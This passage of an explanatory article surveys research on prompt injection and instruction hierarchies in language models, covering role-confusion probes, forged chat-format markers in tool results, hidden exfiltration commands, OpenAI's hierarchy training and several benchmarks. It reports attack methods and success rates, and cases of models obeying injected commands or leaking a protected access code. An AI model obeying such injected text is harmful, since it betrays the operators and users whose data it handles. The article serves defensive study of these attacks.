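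David C therefore suggests treating a model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for one.

Programmers have known about SQL injection for nearly 30 years. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected themselves. After a decade of breaches, better defaults made the attack rare. David C fears that companies adding language models to most of their software will repeat the wave of breaches, without an equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

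### What a common standard would change

Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older version of its documentation, noted that there was not "(yet!)" a standard for these tokens. The current version still describes many possible formats, so the library supplies the right template with each model. The list of messages that goes into the template is more standardized. Hugging Face treats system, user and assistant as the common roles, and many hosting companies accept lists in the form that OpenAI's own service uses. Because developers can often submit the same list to different models, they can easily overlook differences in the resulting sequences.

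If all models used a common format for the sequence itself, a mail filter could look for one set of markers instead of dozens, and software could avoid converting those markers into special tokens when they came from outside sources. Developers could put a policy in the same place on every model and repeat their tests of it more easily after changing suppliers. Hosting companies would be less likely to apply the wrong template.

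A single published format for all models would also make forgery easier when an attacker doesn't know which model reads an email. The attacker currently has to guess the model's template or include imitations of several. Chang and colleagues found that forgeries work better the closer they come to the model's own format, so a shared format would give the attacker the best imitation every time. The benefit to filters would probably outweigh this risk only where applications encoded outside text safely, and Willison complained that many did not.

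Above all, a shared format wouldn't make models obey it. The closest thing to a test is the Gemma 4 family, whose models share a template but differ in size and possibly in training. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, putting a rule in the system message gave it a large advantage on the largest Gemma 4 model and almost none on the smallest. Llama 3.1 8B has a clearly marked system role, but it followed the system message less than any other model in those tests. Ye and colleagues found that models can infer who is speaking from writing style even when the tags indicate a different speaker, and a standard for tags can't control how outsiders write.

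In a 2023 document, OpenAI argued that ChatML could help "mitigate and eventually solve injections", because the model could tell which text came from the developer and which from the user. But the same document advised developers to move instructions to the user message if they didn't work in the system message. OpenAI had trained its models on only a few system messages, so they paid much more attention to examples from the user.

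## How models infer who is speaking

When the stranger's email reaches the mail assistant, a genuine tag marks it as tool output, but the model also has other clues to its source, such as whether it reads like something an employee would type. Ye and colleagues argue that these clues often outweigh the tag. In their theory, called role confusion, models infer a text's source largely from how it reads, so text that resembles a trusted role gains that role's authority. The forwarding command would then succeed because the model treats it as the employee's own request.

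### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

A model may refuse a stranger's command in a tool result through role perception or attack memorisation. With role perception, the model recognises that the command is in a tool result, where text has no authority to give orders, so the wording makes no difference. With attack memorisation, the model refuses because the command resembles attacks from its training. Both lead to refusals of familiar attacks, so testing with those attacks doesn't show which one the model relies on. Repeatedly rewording the command can show this, because memorisation fails once the wording is unfamiliar enough. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mainly on memorisation, pointing out that people who adapt their attacks routinely reach success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

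*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 responds differently to the same instruction when it comes from the user and when it comes from the operator. The researchers wrote system messages for assistants in ten fields, such as finance and law, each with a rule about which requests to refuse. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints, either from the user, who had no right to lift the rule, or at the end of the operator's own system message. The ordinary GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time in the user version and 74% in the system version. After fine-tuning on data meant to teach it to rank instructions by source, it refused 99.8% of the time in the user version and 99.2% in the system version.

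It's debatable what a model should do when an operator contradicts himself, and the test had only 50 samples. But a model that had learned about roles should react differently to the two versions, and the training almost erased the difference.

### How a role probe works

A model's replies can't show whether it mistook the stranger's email for the employee's request or recognised the email as tool output and obeyed it anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, a type of classifier, to estimate from a token's activations which role tag surrounds the token. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B.

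To train such a probe, the researchers took 250 passages of web text that belonged to no role and made five copies of each, wrapped in the tags for system, user, the model's reasoning, the assistant's answer and tool output. The copies had the same words at matching positions, so any systematic difference between their activations had to come from the tag. In ordinary conversations, text inside user tags also tends to look like questions and requests, so a probe trained on them would learn the style along with the tag.

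For a token with activations *h*, the probe gives each role *r* a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

Training adjusts the weights wᵣ and constants bᵣ until the tag that surrounded the token usually gets the highest probability. Ye and colleagues call P(user | h) the token's Userness, and define Systemness and Toolness in the same way. A Userness of 90% means that, according to the probe, the token's activations closely resemble those of text inside user tags. Ye and colleagues scored only the text between the tags, and used only probes that could also identify the roles in real conversations they had never seen.

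In one test, researchers ran a conversation about growing tomatoes through OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A probe for reasoning gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85%, the user's messages 3%, and the model's answers 5%. When the researchers deleted every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%, although a probe that responded only to tags should have lost the signal. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85%. It seems that a role's typical style and its tag affect the model's activations in much the same way, and that style has the stronger effect.

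### User-like text inside a tool result

The researchers then put user-style text inside tool tags, as happens when a model reads an email that contains a request. They used 200 real conversations and four open models. If the tags determined the perceived role, Userness would fall to about zero and Toolness would rise to nearly 100%.

| Model | Userness inside user tags | Userness inside tool tags | Toolness inside tool tags |
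|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points, leaving it between 76% and 88%. These are middle-layer figures, but the pattern held across each model's layers.

Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness affects what a model does by asking an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same hidden command to send out a file of secrets, surrounded by one of 212 variants of text. Some variants stated that the text came from the user or from a tool, others imitated the message headers of various chat formats, and 30 gave no sign of a role. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

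Variants that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. These variants might be better attacks for some other reason, so the researchers also compared attempts that declared the same role. In their regression, each additional 10 points of Userness still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Other differences in the surrounding text could explain part of that, but the probe scores the input alone, before the model responds.

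Similarly, when the researchers disguised a justification as the model's own reasoning, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 10% when they rewrote the same argument in a different style.

Role confusion can happen without an attacker. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. If the mail assistant did this, it could mistake its own text for the user's permission to send a message.

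### How text loses its "system" status with position

System prompts tend to lose priority as they get longer, and swapping the contents of the system and user messages often leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Ye and colleagues used their gpt-oss-20b probes to investigate why. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system message at token 100 with its correct tags. Systemness should have jumped at token 100 if the model relied on tags to identify system text, but should have depended on each token's position, whatever its tag, if the model relied on position.

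Systemness varied with position. Untagged text at the very start scored close to 100%, and the score then fell almost steadily. The real system message at token 100 scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it, so its tags did not restore the score. When the researchers left the system message in its usual place at the start, Systemness still dropped quickly as the text went on. The probes' training can't have produced this pattern, because position in the training data gave no information about the tag.

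A rule deep in a long system prompt may carry less weight than one at the top, but there is less support for concluding that repeating it later under a system tag is useless. In the WhoWins tests on gpt-oss, an operator's instruction sent last did much better under the developer tag than as a labelled user message, so a late tag can change what the model does even if the probe detects little Systemness. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, since gpt-oss has separate system and developer roles and Ye and colleagues inserted only a system message.

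A drop in Systemness also can't produce a recency effect by itself, because the stranger's command comes even later than the rule and so should look even less like system text. The theory also has to claim that the command gains authority by looking like the user's text, while the operator's rule looks less like system text the further it is from the start.

Ye and colleagues tested a version of this on 160 prompts, adapted from Geng and colleagues, in which the system and user messages conflicted. Before the model replied, they computed the ratio of Systemness to Userness and used it to predict whether the user's instruction would win. The ratio scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the number of tokens scored 0.59. Role perception therefore helps predict the outcome, but far from perfectly. All the position results come from one model, and the researchers note that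 developers train models on system prompts in very different ways.

### Shortcuts in place of roles

Wang and colleagues had already found a similar dependence on position in models' behaviour. They trained models on harmless examples and tested them on attacks, so a model couldn't do well by memorising attacks. They treated everything in the system message as an instruction and everything in the user message as data.

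The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples built from 50 system instructions, with user messages that could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the system message asked the model to classify a question as calling for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply was "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality. In the test, the model had to protect a password from attacks that players had devised in online games. The researchers repeated the work on Gemma 2 9B.

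Training helped a great deal on some attacks, but the model had learned to recognize certain kinds of task rather than roles. It treated tasks such as checking grammar as instructions wherever they appeared, and its replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Adding swapped examples to the training set largely removed this shortcut. The table gives the share of attacks that Llama 3 8B withstood. Its last column gives the results of a different remedy, a gap in position numbers, used with the original training set.

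| Attack set | Before training | Original training set | Swapped examples added | Position gap, original set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The model trained on swapped examples relied on another shortcut. Its defence weakened sharply when the researchers put general remarks, such as advice to be accurate, before the main instruction in the system message. In a simplified version of the test, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same remarks did much less harm when placed after the instruction. To check whether distance, rather than the content of the remarks, was the cause, the researchers inserted empty tokens instead, and in another test changed only the numbers that encode each token's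 position. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the system's text as instructions as that text moved further from the start. Wang and colleagues infer that the model gave special status to the opening tokens and treated all later text, including the main instruction and the attack, as equal in status.

They suspect that models take such shortcuts because the tags are a weak signal. Tags are rare in pretraining text, whereas models are already very good at marking the start of the input. Fine-tuning the tags' representations barely helped, so they also changed the position numbers of the user's tokens. If the last system token has number 8, the first user token would normally have number 9. With a gap of 512, it gets 521, and the numbering continues from there. The order within each message stays the same, but every user token's number now helps show which side of the boundary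 it is on.

Llama and Gemma models fine-tuned with this gap also resisted attacks better when general remarks came first, and their accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by only one or two points. Without the swapped examples, however, the Llama model still gave in to most hijacking attempts, as the table shows. The design also assumes that user text is never an instruction. In the mail assistant, the employee does give instructions, and the most important boundary is between the employee's message and the tool result.

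### Why training doesn't rule the shortcuts out

In principle, a model could identify the source of any message by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name beside it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, needs only two layers to do this. Their construction has a setting η, between 0 and 1, for how much a forged marker counts as a real one. At η = 0 the network always identifies the true role, and at η = 1 a forged marker makes it identify the wrong one. But on conversations without forged markers, every value of η gives the same output, so training on ordinary conversations does not push the network toward η = 0.

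Training a model to resist attacks can replace one wrong rule for inferring roles with another. Edelman and colleagues trained a small network on artificial conversations, and after instruction tuning it inferred roles from content. When they then trained it to resist misleading content, it switched to inferring roles from structure but accepted forged markers as real. They found a similar gap in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning it against misleading content made it resist new examples of the same kind, but it remained vulnerable to forgeries of its own chat format. Fine-tuning it against forged markers did not make it more resistant to misleading content.

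These results refine the theory of Ye and colleagues that models infer who is speaking mainly from style. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool. Misleading content rarely fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but forged markers did, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was more often wrong about misleading content. Most real forgeries can combine misleading content with forged markers.

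In tests with simulated tools such as a mailbox and a calendar, the researchers placed a fake user message with imitation markers inside a tool result. The attacker's task was as ordinary as the user's, so models had no reason to refuse it as suspicious. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

On AgentDojo, where many of the attacker's tasks are plainly malicious, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 carried out forged requests about as often as real requests from the user. GPT-5.4 did the task 49.8% of the time when the real user asked and 47.8% when the request was forged. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 28.6% and 29.7%.

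The setup favoured the attacker, who could insert any characters into the tool result. With AgentDojo's usual formatting, which escapes special characters, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. It worked on both models when the tool result was JSON with escaped quotation marks and line breaks. The data format can therefore affect whether the attack works, but it isn't a dependable defence.

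### Perceiving a role correctly and still disobeying

An injection can succeed without role confusion. A model may recognize that a command came from a tool and still follow it, because the command looks helpful or because the model gives little weight to the ranking of sources. Balp-Straffon and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user, although its activations already indicate which side will win.

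In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command, such as adding two numbers, either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. Both versions were user messages, and the researchers varied the quotation marks so that formatting didn't reveal which version was which. A probe distinguished the two uses with a score of 0.92 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (0.5 is chance). The models therefore represented a difference that the role tags didn't mark.

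They then altered Qwen's activations along the direction that separated instructions from data and checked whether the model chose a different tool. In layers 8 to 16 the change never altered the choice, though a probe could already read the role from the activations. In layers 18 to 22 it altered 82% to 98% of choices. Information about a role can be present in a model's earlier layers before it has much influence on what the model does.

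Results from Ye and colleagues also suggest that a model can perceive text as the user's without obeying it. User-style text in tool tags had nearly the same Userness on gpt-oss-120b as on gpt-oss-20b. But when they hid ordinary commands in web pages, without forged reasoning, the smaller model complied 26% of the time and the larger one at most 2%. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is loose, but something other than perceived role must account for much of the difference in compliance. Ye and colleagues would call that factor attack memorisation, though the difference still matters to an operator choosing between the models.

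The most direct evidence from Ye and colleagues, the position result and the link between Userness and compliance, comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. That model is a favourable test case, because Ye and colleagues say that a linear probe separates its roles unusually easily, whereas many other models don't keep reasoning as distinct. A linear probe can also miss a role that a model represents in a more complicated way. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt the probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model and used Systemness to detect attacks, but scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, too low for a dependable detector.

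Probes can also learn something other than what their designers intended. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a probe trained in the usual way to spot attacks on Qwen3-8B scored perfectly on the standard test but also flagged 98% of harmless look-alike texts. Role probes learn from neutral text rather than attacks, so this failure doesn't carry over to them directly, but it does show why Ye and colleagues were right to check their scores against the model's later behavior.

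Ye and colleagues report that the newest closed models, unlike those in the original experiments, mostly resist forged reasoning. The models seem to do this by distrusting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own rather than by reading the tags. Ye and colleagues consider this a safety problem in itself, because if a model can discount its own reasoning as a possible forgery, that reasoning is a less reliable guide to what the model will do next. The evidence for this explanation is informal, but forged user messages succeed against Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, which supports the broader claim that resistance to one kind of imitation needn't extend to others.

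Edelman and colleagues found a more direct sign that models tend to obey injections when they mistake who wrote them. When asked who had written each part of a tool result, the models named the wrong source for exactly those injections that had succeeded. An attacker can defeat this test by telling the model in advance how to answer, so the researchers trained role probes on whole conversations filled with random words. The probes separated clean tool results from forged user messages almost perfectly, including forged messages that told the model how to answer.

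The application always has the true role of each message, so it can flag any message that the probe assigns to a different role. This check won't catch an email that manipulates the model without imitating the employee, such as one that presents the forwarding as a routine step in handling the mail.

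## Training models to rank instructions by source

Even a model that correctly recognises the stranger's email as tool output must still learn to put the operator's rule first. Developers try to teach this by training models on an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's hierarchy ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model on this ranking and defines it precisely enough to apply by hand.

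### The ranking as a procedure

Each role's instructions allow some replies and rule out others. Let C₁ be the set of replies that the highest-ranked role allows, C₂ the set that the next role allows, and so on. The procedure starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes down the ranks:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets share at least one reply

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The symbol ∩ means the replies that two sets have in common. Each role narrows the choice, unless its instructions would leave no reply at all, in which case the model ignores them. The model may give any reply that remains at the end. In the mail assistant, the operator's rule has the developer's rank:

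| Role | Instruction | Replies that remain |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI's general rules, which don't affect this request | All replies |
| Developer | Send mail only inside the company | Those that send nothing outside |
| User | Summarise the inbox | Those that summarise the inbox and send nothing outside |
| Tool | Forward everything to an outside address | The same as before, because no remaining reply forwards the mail outside |

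The messages here happen to arrive in order of rank, but the order in which they arrive doesn't affect the result. If the application had loaded the stranger's command first, as a saved note with the tool's rank, each role would still allow the same replies.

The order in which the model applies the ranks matters. If it worked from the newest message to the oldest, it would first keep only the replies that forward the mail outside, then those that also summarise the inbox. None of these would satisfy the operator's rule, so the model would skip the rule, summarise the inbox and forward the mail. A model with a strong recency effect behaves as if it applied the ranks in this wrong order.

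Taken literally, the procedure would keep the stranger's command if the stranger asked the assistant to forward the inbox to a colleague inside the company, because a reply could do that and still satisfy the operator and the employee. OpenAI's rules avoid this problem by giving tool output no authority unless a higher level grants it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) avoids it by treating any action as a conflict if it falls outside the scope that higher-ranked sources have authorised. The employee asked only for a summary, so forwarding mail to anyone would exceed that scope.

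The procedure also works better when applied to each instruction separately than to each role as a whole. If the employee asks the assistant to write a summary and send it to an outside accountant, but sending it is not permitted, the assistant can treat these as two instructions and write the summary without sending it. Ignoring the whole message would lose the summary too.

### Instructions of equal rank

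The ranking alone can't settle a conflict between instructions from the same role, such as when an employee asks for a summary in French and then asks for it in English. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the later instruction overrides the earlier one, and Guo and colleagues give the same rule to a model that checks replies for violations.

A later instruction doesn't always override an earlier one at the same level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, summarises the order within a level as explicit over implicit, then later over earlier. If the employee has explicitly asked for English summaries and then writes in French, the switch implies a preference but doesn't cancel the request.

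OpenAI also gives authority levels to its own policies. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that operators and users can override defaults but not hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb. A user who asks the model to roast them should generally get a roast, because the default against abuse ranks below the request. Users can change the model's tone implicitly, but they must ask explicitly before it departs from a default such as truthfulness.

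Models don't apply the equal-rank rule reliably. In WhoWins, every model tested usually followed the first of two conflicting lines in the same message. The rule also makes mistakes about the source more harmful. If the model mistakes part of the stranger's email for a new message from the employee, the command gains the user's rank and, because it comes later, replaces the real request. The operator's ban on outside mail would still apply, but nothing in the ranking would stop the assistant from deleting the inbox.

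### How the training began

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They wanted a model to keep following lower-ranked instructions that did no harm, so they divided lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" gives the example of a chatbot that sells cars. A user's request to speak Spanish is aligned because it fits the operator's purpose. An instruction to become a gardening helper is misaligned. A question about the equations of fluid flow is also misaligned because it has nothing to do with cars, even though it doesn't contradict the operator. The model should follow aligned instructions, ignore misaligned ones where it can, and refuse if it has no other way to continue.

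Wallace et al. (2024) used language models to generate the training data. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They put these pieces in messages of different rank and trained the model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to reply as if it had never seen them.

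Tasks such as translation needed stricter treatment, because any instruction in the text is part of the text to be processed. The team generated answers using a system message that told the model to treat such instructions as data, and discarded cases where the model followed them anyway. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the extra message. When asked to translate a text containing a command into Spanish, the trained model translated the command, while the untrained model obeyed it.

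For indirect injection, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it confused the original model. They trained the model to answer as if the planted text weren't there. Their method assumed that no instruction in tool output is legitimate, even if the user has asked the model to follow it. They listed better handling of such conflicts as future work.

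They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a copy that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. The largest gain, 63%, was in resistance to attacks that extract the system message. To test whether the model would generalise, they left jailbreaks, password theft and injections through tools other than the browser out of the training data. Resistance to these attacks rose by up to 34%. The model's general abilities stayed about the same.

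The trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests, one made up of ordinary questions about the system message and the other of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Both tests used the kinds of request most likely to cause unnecessary refusals, so they probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Wang and colleagues' later tests of a GPT-3.5 model trained on such data suggest that the training also taught shortcuts.

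### IH-Challenge, step by step

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write replies like the ones that scored well. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three pitfalls of this method. A model can fail a task because the instructions are too complicated, even if it understands the ranking. If a second model scores the replies, it can score them wrongly. And the model being trained can earn a high score with a useless shortcut, such as refusing everything.

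The team therefore chose simple tasks that a short program could score. Each task has a higher-ranked message, such as an order to answer only "Yes" or "No", and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message meant to make the model disobey. The program checks only whether the reply satisfies the higher-ranked message, so it works whatever an attacker puts in the slot.

One of the team's examples shows why they avoided using a model as a judge. The system message allowed only the replies "positive", "negative" and "neutral", in lower case. The developer message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly replied "positive", but the judge model scored this as a win for the attacker.

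A language model wrote the tasks and their scoring programs, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. The team discarded any program that didn't separate the passing samples from the failing ones, then reviewed the rest by hand. Some tasks have a single rule, others combine two to six, and others require the model to sort a message into a category and answer in a fixed format. Another group penalises unnecessary refusals. In one of these tasks, the system message protects a secret PIN, and the user asks for a made-up PIN for testing, worded to sound like a forbidden request.

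The lower-ranked messages come from an attacker model with no safety training, which writes them while the other model is learning. Each training step has five parts:

1. The attacker reads the higher-ranked instruction and drafts a message meant to make the model break it.
2. The software puts the draft into the empty slot, gets a reply from the current version of the model and scores it.
3. The attacker sees the result and revises the message, repeating the test until it stops or uses up its allowance.
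4. The model being trained writes several replies to the final message, and the program scores each one.
5. The training adjusts the model toward the replies that passed.

The attacker doesn't learn from one step to the next, but its messages get harder because it tests them against a steadily improving model. The team also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve the model's other abilities.

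### What the training gained and what it cost

The team started from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The table compares it with the trained version:

| Measure | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
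| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| How often its chat replies beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| Score for the style that users prefer | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The perfect score on the internal test was against a fixed set of attacks, so the results against human attackers are more informative. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers and usually offered a $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type, shared among those who succeeded. Attackers beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model on 11.7%, despite averaging 52 attempts per task on the trained model and 33 on the original. When a second copy of the trained model checked the replies for violations, the attackers' success rate fell to 7.1%.

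Attempts succeeded 0.4% of the time on average against the trained model, down from 1.5%. That is a large improvement, but 0.4% is still worrying when a stranger can send the mail assistant any number of emails. The stranger would have less feedback than these attackers, who could see the model's replies. The team also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually, and the checking model slowed the rise.

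OpenAI's summary lists the drops in chat quality under the heading "No capability regressions", while the researchers call them slight regressions. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions stayed level or rose by a point. Still, a developer who trained a model this way would give up some of its appeal in ordinary conversation for protection against rare attacks.

The tasks that penalise unnecessary refusals were important for keeping the model helpful. Without them, the model resisted attacks slightly better, at 95.7% against 94.1%, but its score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

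Training also made simpler defences less useful. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one made the original GPT-5 Mini more resistant, with a small loss of ability. On the trained model, such additions improved resistance only slightly and reduced ability more, and some lowered both.

### Commands that arrive through tools

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compares how models handle a user who contradicts the system message and a tool result that contradicts the user. The researchers ran its 2,323 conflicts and 365 scenarios without conflict five times on 32 model configurations. Some scenarios give the model a simulated coding, retail or health-support job in which it chooses its own tools, and the injected command appears in a file, a product description or a support ticket.

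The scores below are the shares of conflicts in which the model kept to the higher-ranked instruction, weighted so that each type of rule counts equally:

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
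| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The strongest models now score far above the best models in IHEval, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. Grok's scores show that a model can obey the operator over a user and still often follow instructions in a tool result, so a company choosing a model for the mail assistant would learn little from the first column alone.

How often models resisted commands in tool results depended heavily on the type of command. On average, they resisted 49.8% of attempts to change the language or format of the reply, 80.3% of attempts to extract private information, and 94.0% of attempts to close other customers' support tickets. A model that ignored commands because of their source should have resisted all three types about equally. The pattern fits better with Ye and colleagues' theory that models mostly recognise commands that look like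 attacks. McCauley and colleagues couldn't rule out that safety training against particular actions had affected some scores.

Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, since it resisted every type of command in tool results every time. When system and user instructions conflicted, however, it followed the system message's rules about which tools it could call only 81.6% of the time. Many models did poorly on these rules. When the system message banned all tool calls, the average model complied 53.2% of the time.

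When a model resisted the command, it usually still completed the user's task. McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 replies that had passed the tool test, and a judge model rated 79% of them as fully completing the task and another 17% as substantially completing it.

All of these attacks came from fixed templates, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts. GPT 5.4 scored 95.0% when the templates added formatting that imitated the end of the tool result, but in Edelman and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, it carried out forged user requests about as often as real ones. The two tests used different tasks, but the quality of the imitation probably explains much of the difference in results.

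OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI also notes that a model can give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### Longer conversations

McCauley and colleagues tested single requests, but a system message can be many turns old by the time a conflict arises. Kariyappa and Suh put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the user message that contradicted it. In their tests of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failures generally became more common as the number of exchanges increased.

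To find where each failure began, an evaluator model read the reasoning that each model wrote before its reply. A model can overlook the relevant instruction, notice both instructions but rank them wrongly, or rank them correctly and then break the rule anyway. When the instructions were close together, Qwen's failures were mostly ranking errors. On formatting tasks, it overlooked the system's rule more often as the conversation grew longer. Claude's failures on safety tasks mostly came after it had ranked the instructions correctly. In one example, a system message forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. Claude noted in its reasoning that the reply must not contain the access code, then wrote pseudocode that included it.

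Written reasoning isn't a complete record of what a model computes, so these labels may indicate the cause but don't prove it. They still suggest different remedies, because more training in ranking instructions won't help a model that has lost track of the rule.

In a smaller experiment, the system message told Gemma to answer only in English, and the last user message asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange and never after eight. But when Kariyappa and Suh asked it whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it almost always answered correctly, however long the conversation was. The experiment tested only one rule, and Gemma's failure rate on the broader formatting tasks stayed fairly low. Still, the result shows that a model can identify a conflict when asked about it and fail to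 act on it during an ordinary task.

Kariyappa and Suh used that ability as a defence. In one version, a second run of the same model checks the conversation for conflicts while the main run prepares its answer. If it finds one, the software discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. In the other, the model drafts a reply, checks it against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrites it if necessary. Checking the draft reduced failures on the formatting tasks by 81% to 99%, depending on the model, but increased the typical waiting time by 48%, compared with 17% for the parallel check.

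The gains were smaller against an attacker that revised its messages. On GPT-5.3, the parallel check cut successful attacks by 45% and the draft check by 30%. The parallel check had detected the conflict in nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, so the model had received a warning but followed the attacker's instructions anyway.

### More ranks than there are roles

A mail assistant may need more than four ranks. The company might trust its head office over a branch manager, and a manager over a temporary worker, though all of them write as users. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from IHEval's) tests whether models can follow a ranking that the operator sets in the prompt. Its benchmark, ManyIH, puts a numbered tag around each instruction and tells the model that the lower number takes priority. If two instructions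 have the same number, the later one takes priority.

Half of the 853 tasks are programming problems with up to 12 ranks of contradictory style rules, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces. The others add conflicts to realistic instructions for 46 kinds of AI agent. The best of 13 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI reported more than 99% in GPT-5's system card on tests with two ranks, such as tests of protecting the system prompt.

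These figures understate how well the models handle individual conflicts, because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction. On programming problems, the code must also work. The agent tasks average nearly 13 winning instructions each. A model with an independent 93% chance of following each instruction would pass a task with 12 of them only about 42% of the time. Human checks of the benchmark suggest that a score of at least 80% is attainable.

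When the researchers kept the number of winning instructions fixed but increased the number of ranks from 6 to 12, along with the number of conflicts, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. This shows that the conflicts themselves cause difficulty, although the design can't separate the effect of more ranks from that of more conflicts.

Models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In a version where higher numbers won, the researchers changed each number by up to three without changing the order. On five of the six models tested, between 8% and 17% of the programming results switched between pass and fail, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks from 15.5% with none to 60.9% at the high setting, where its gains levelled off. In tests with two declared ranks, WhoWins found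 a similar benefit from reasoning.

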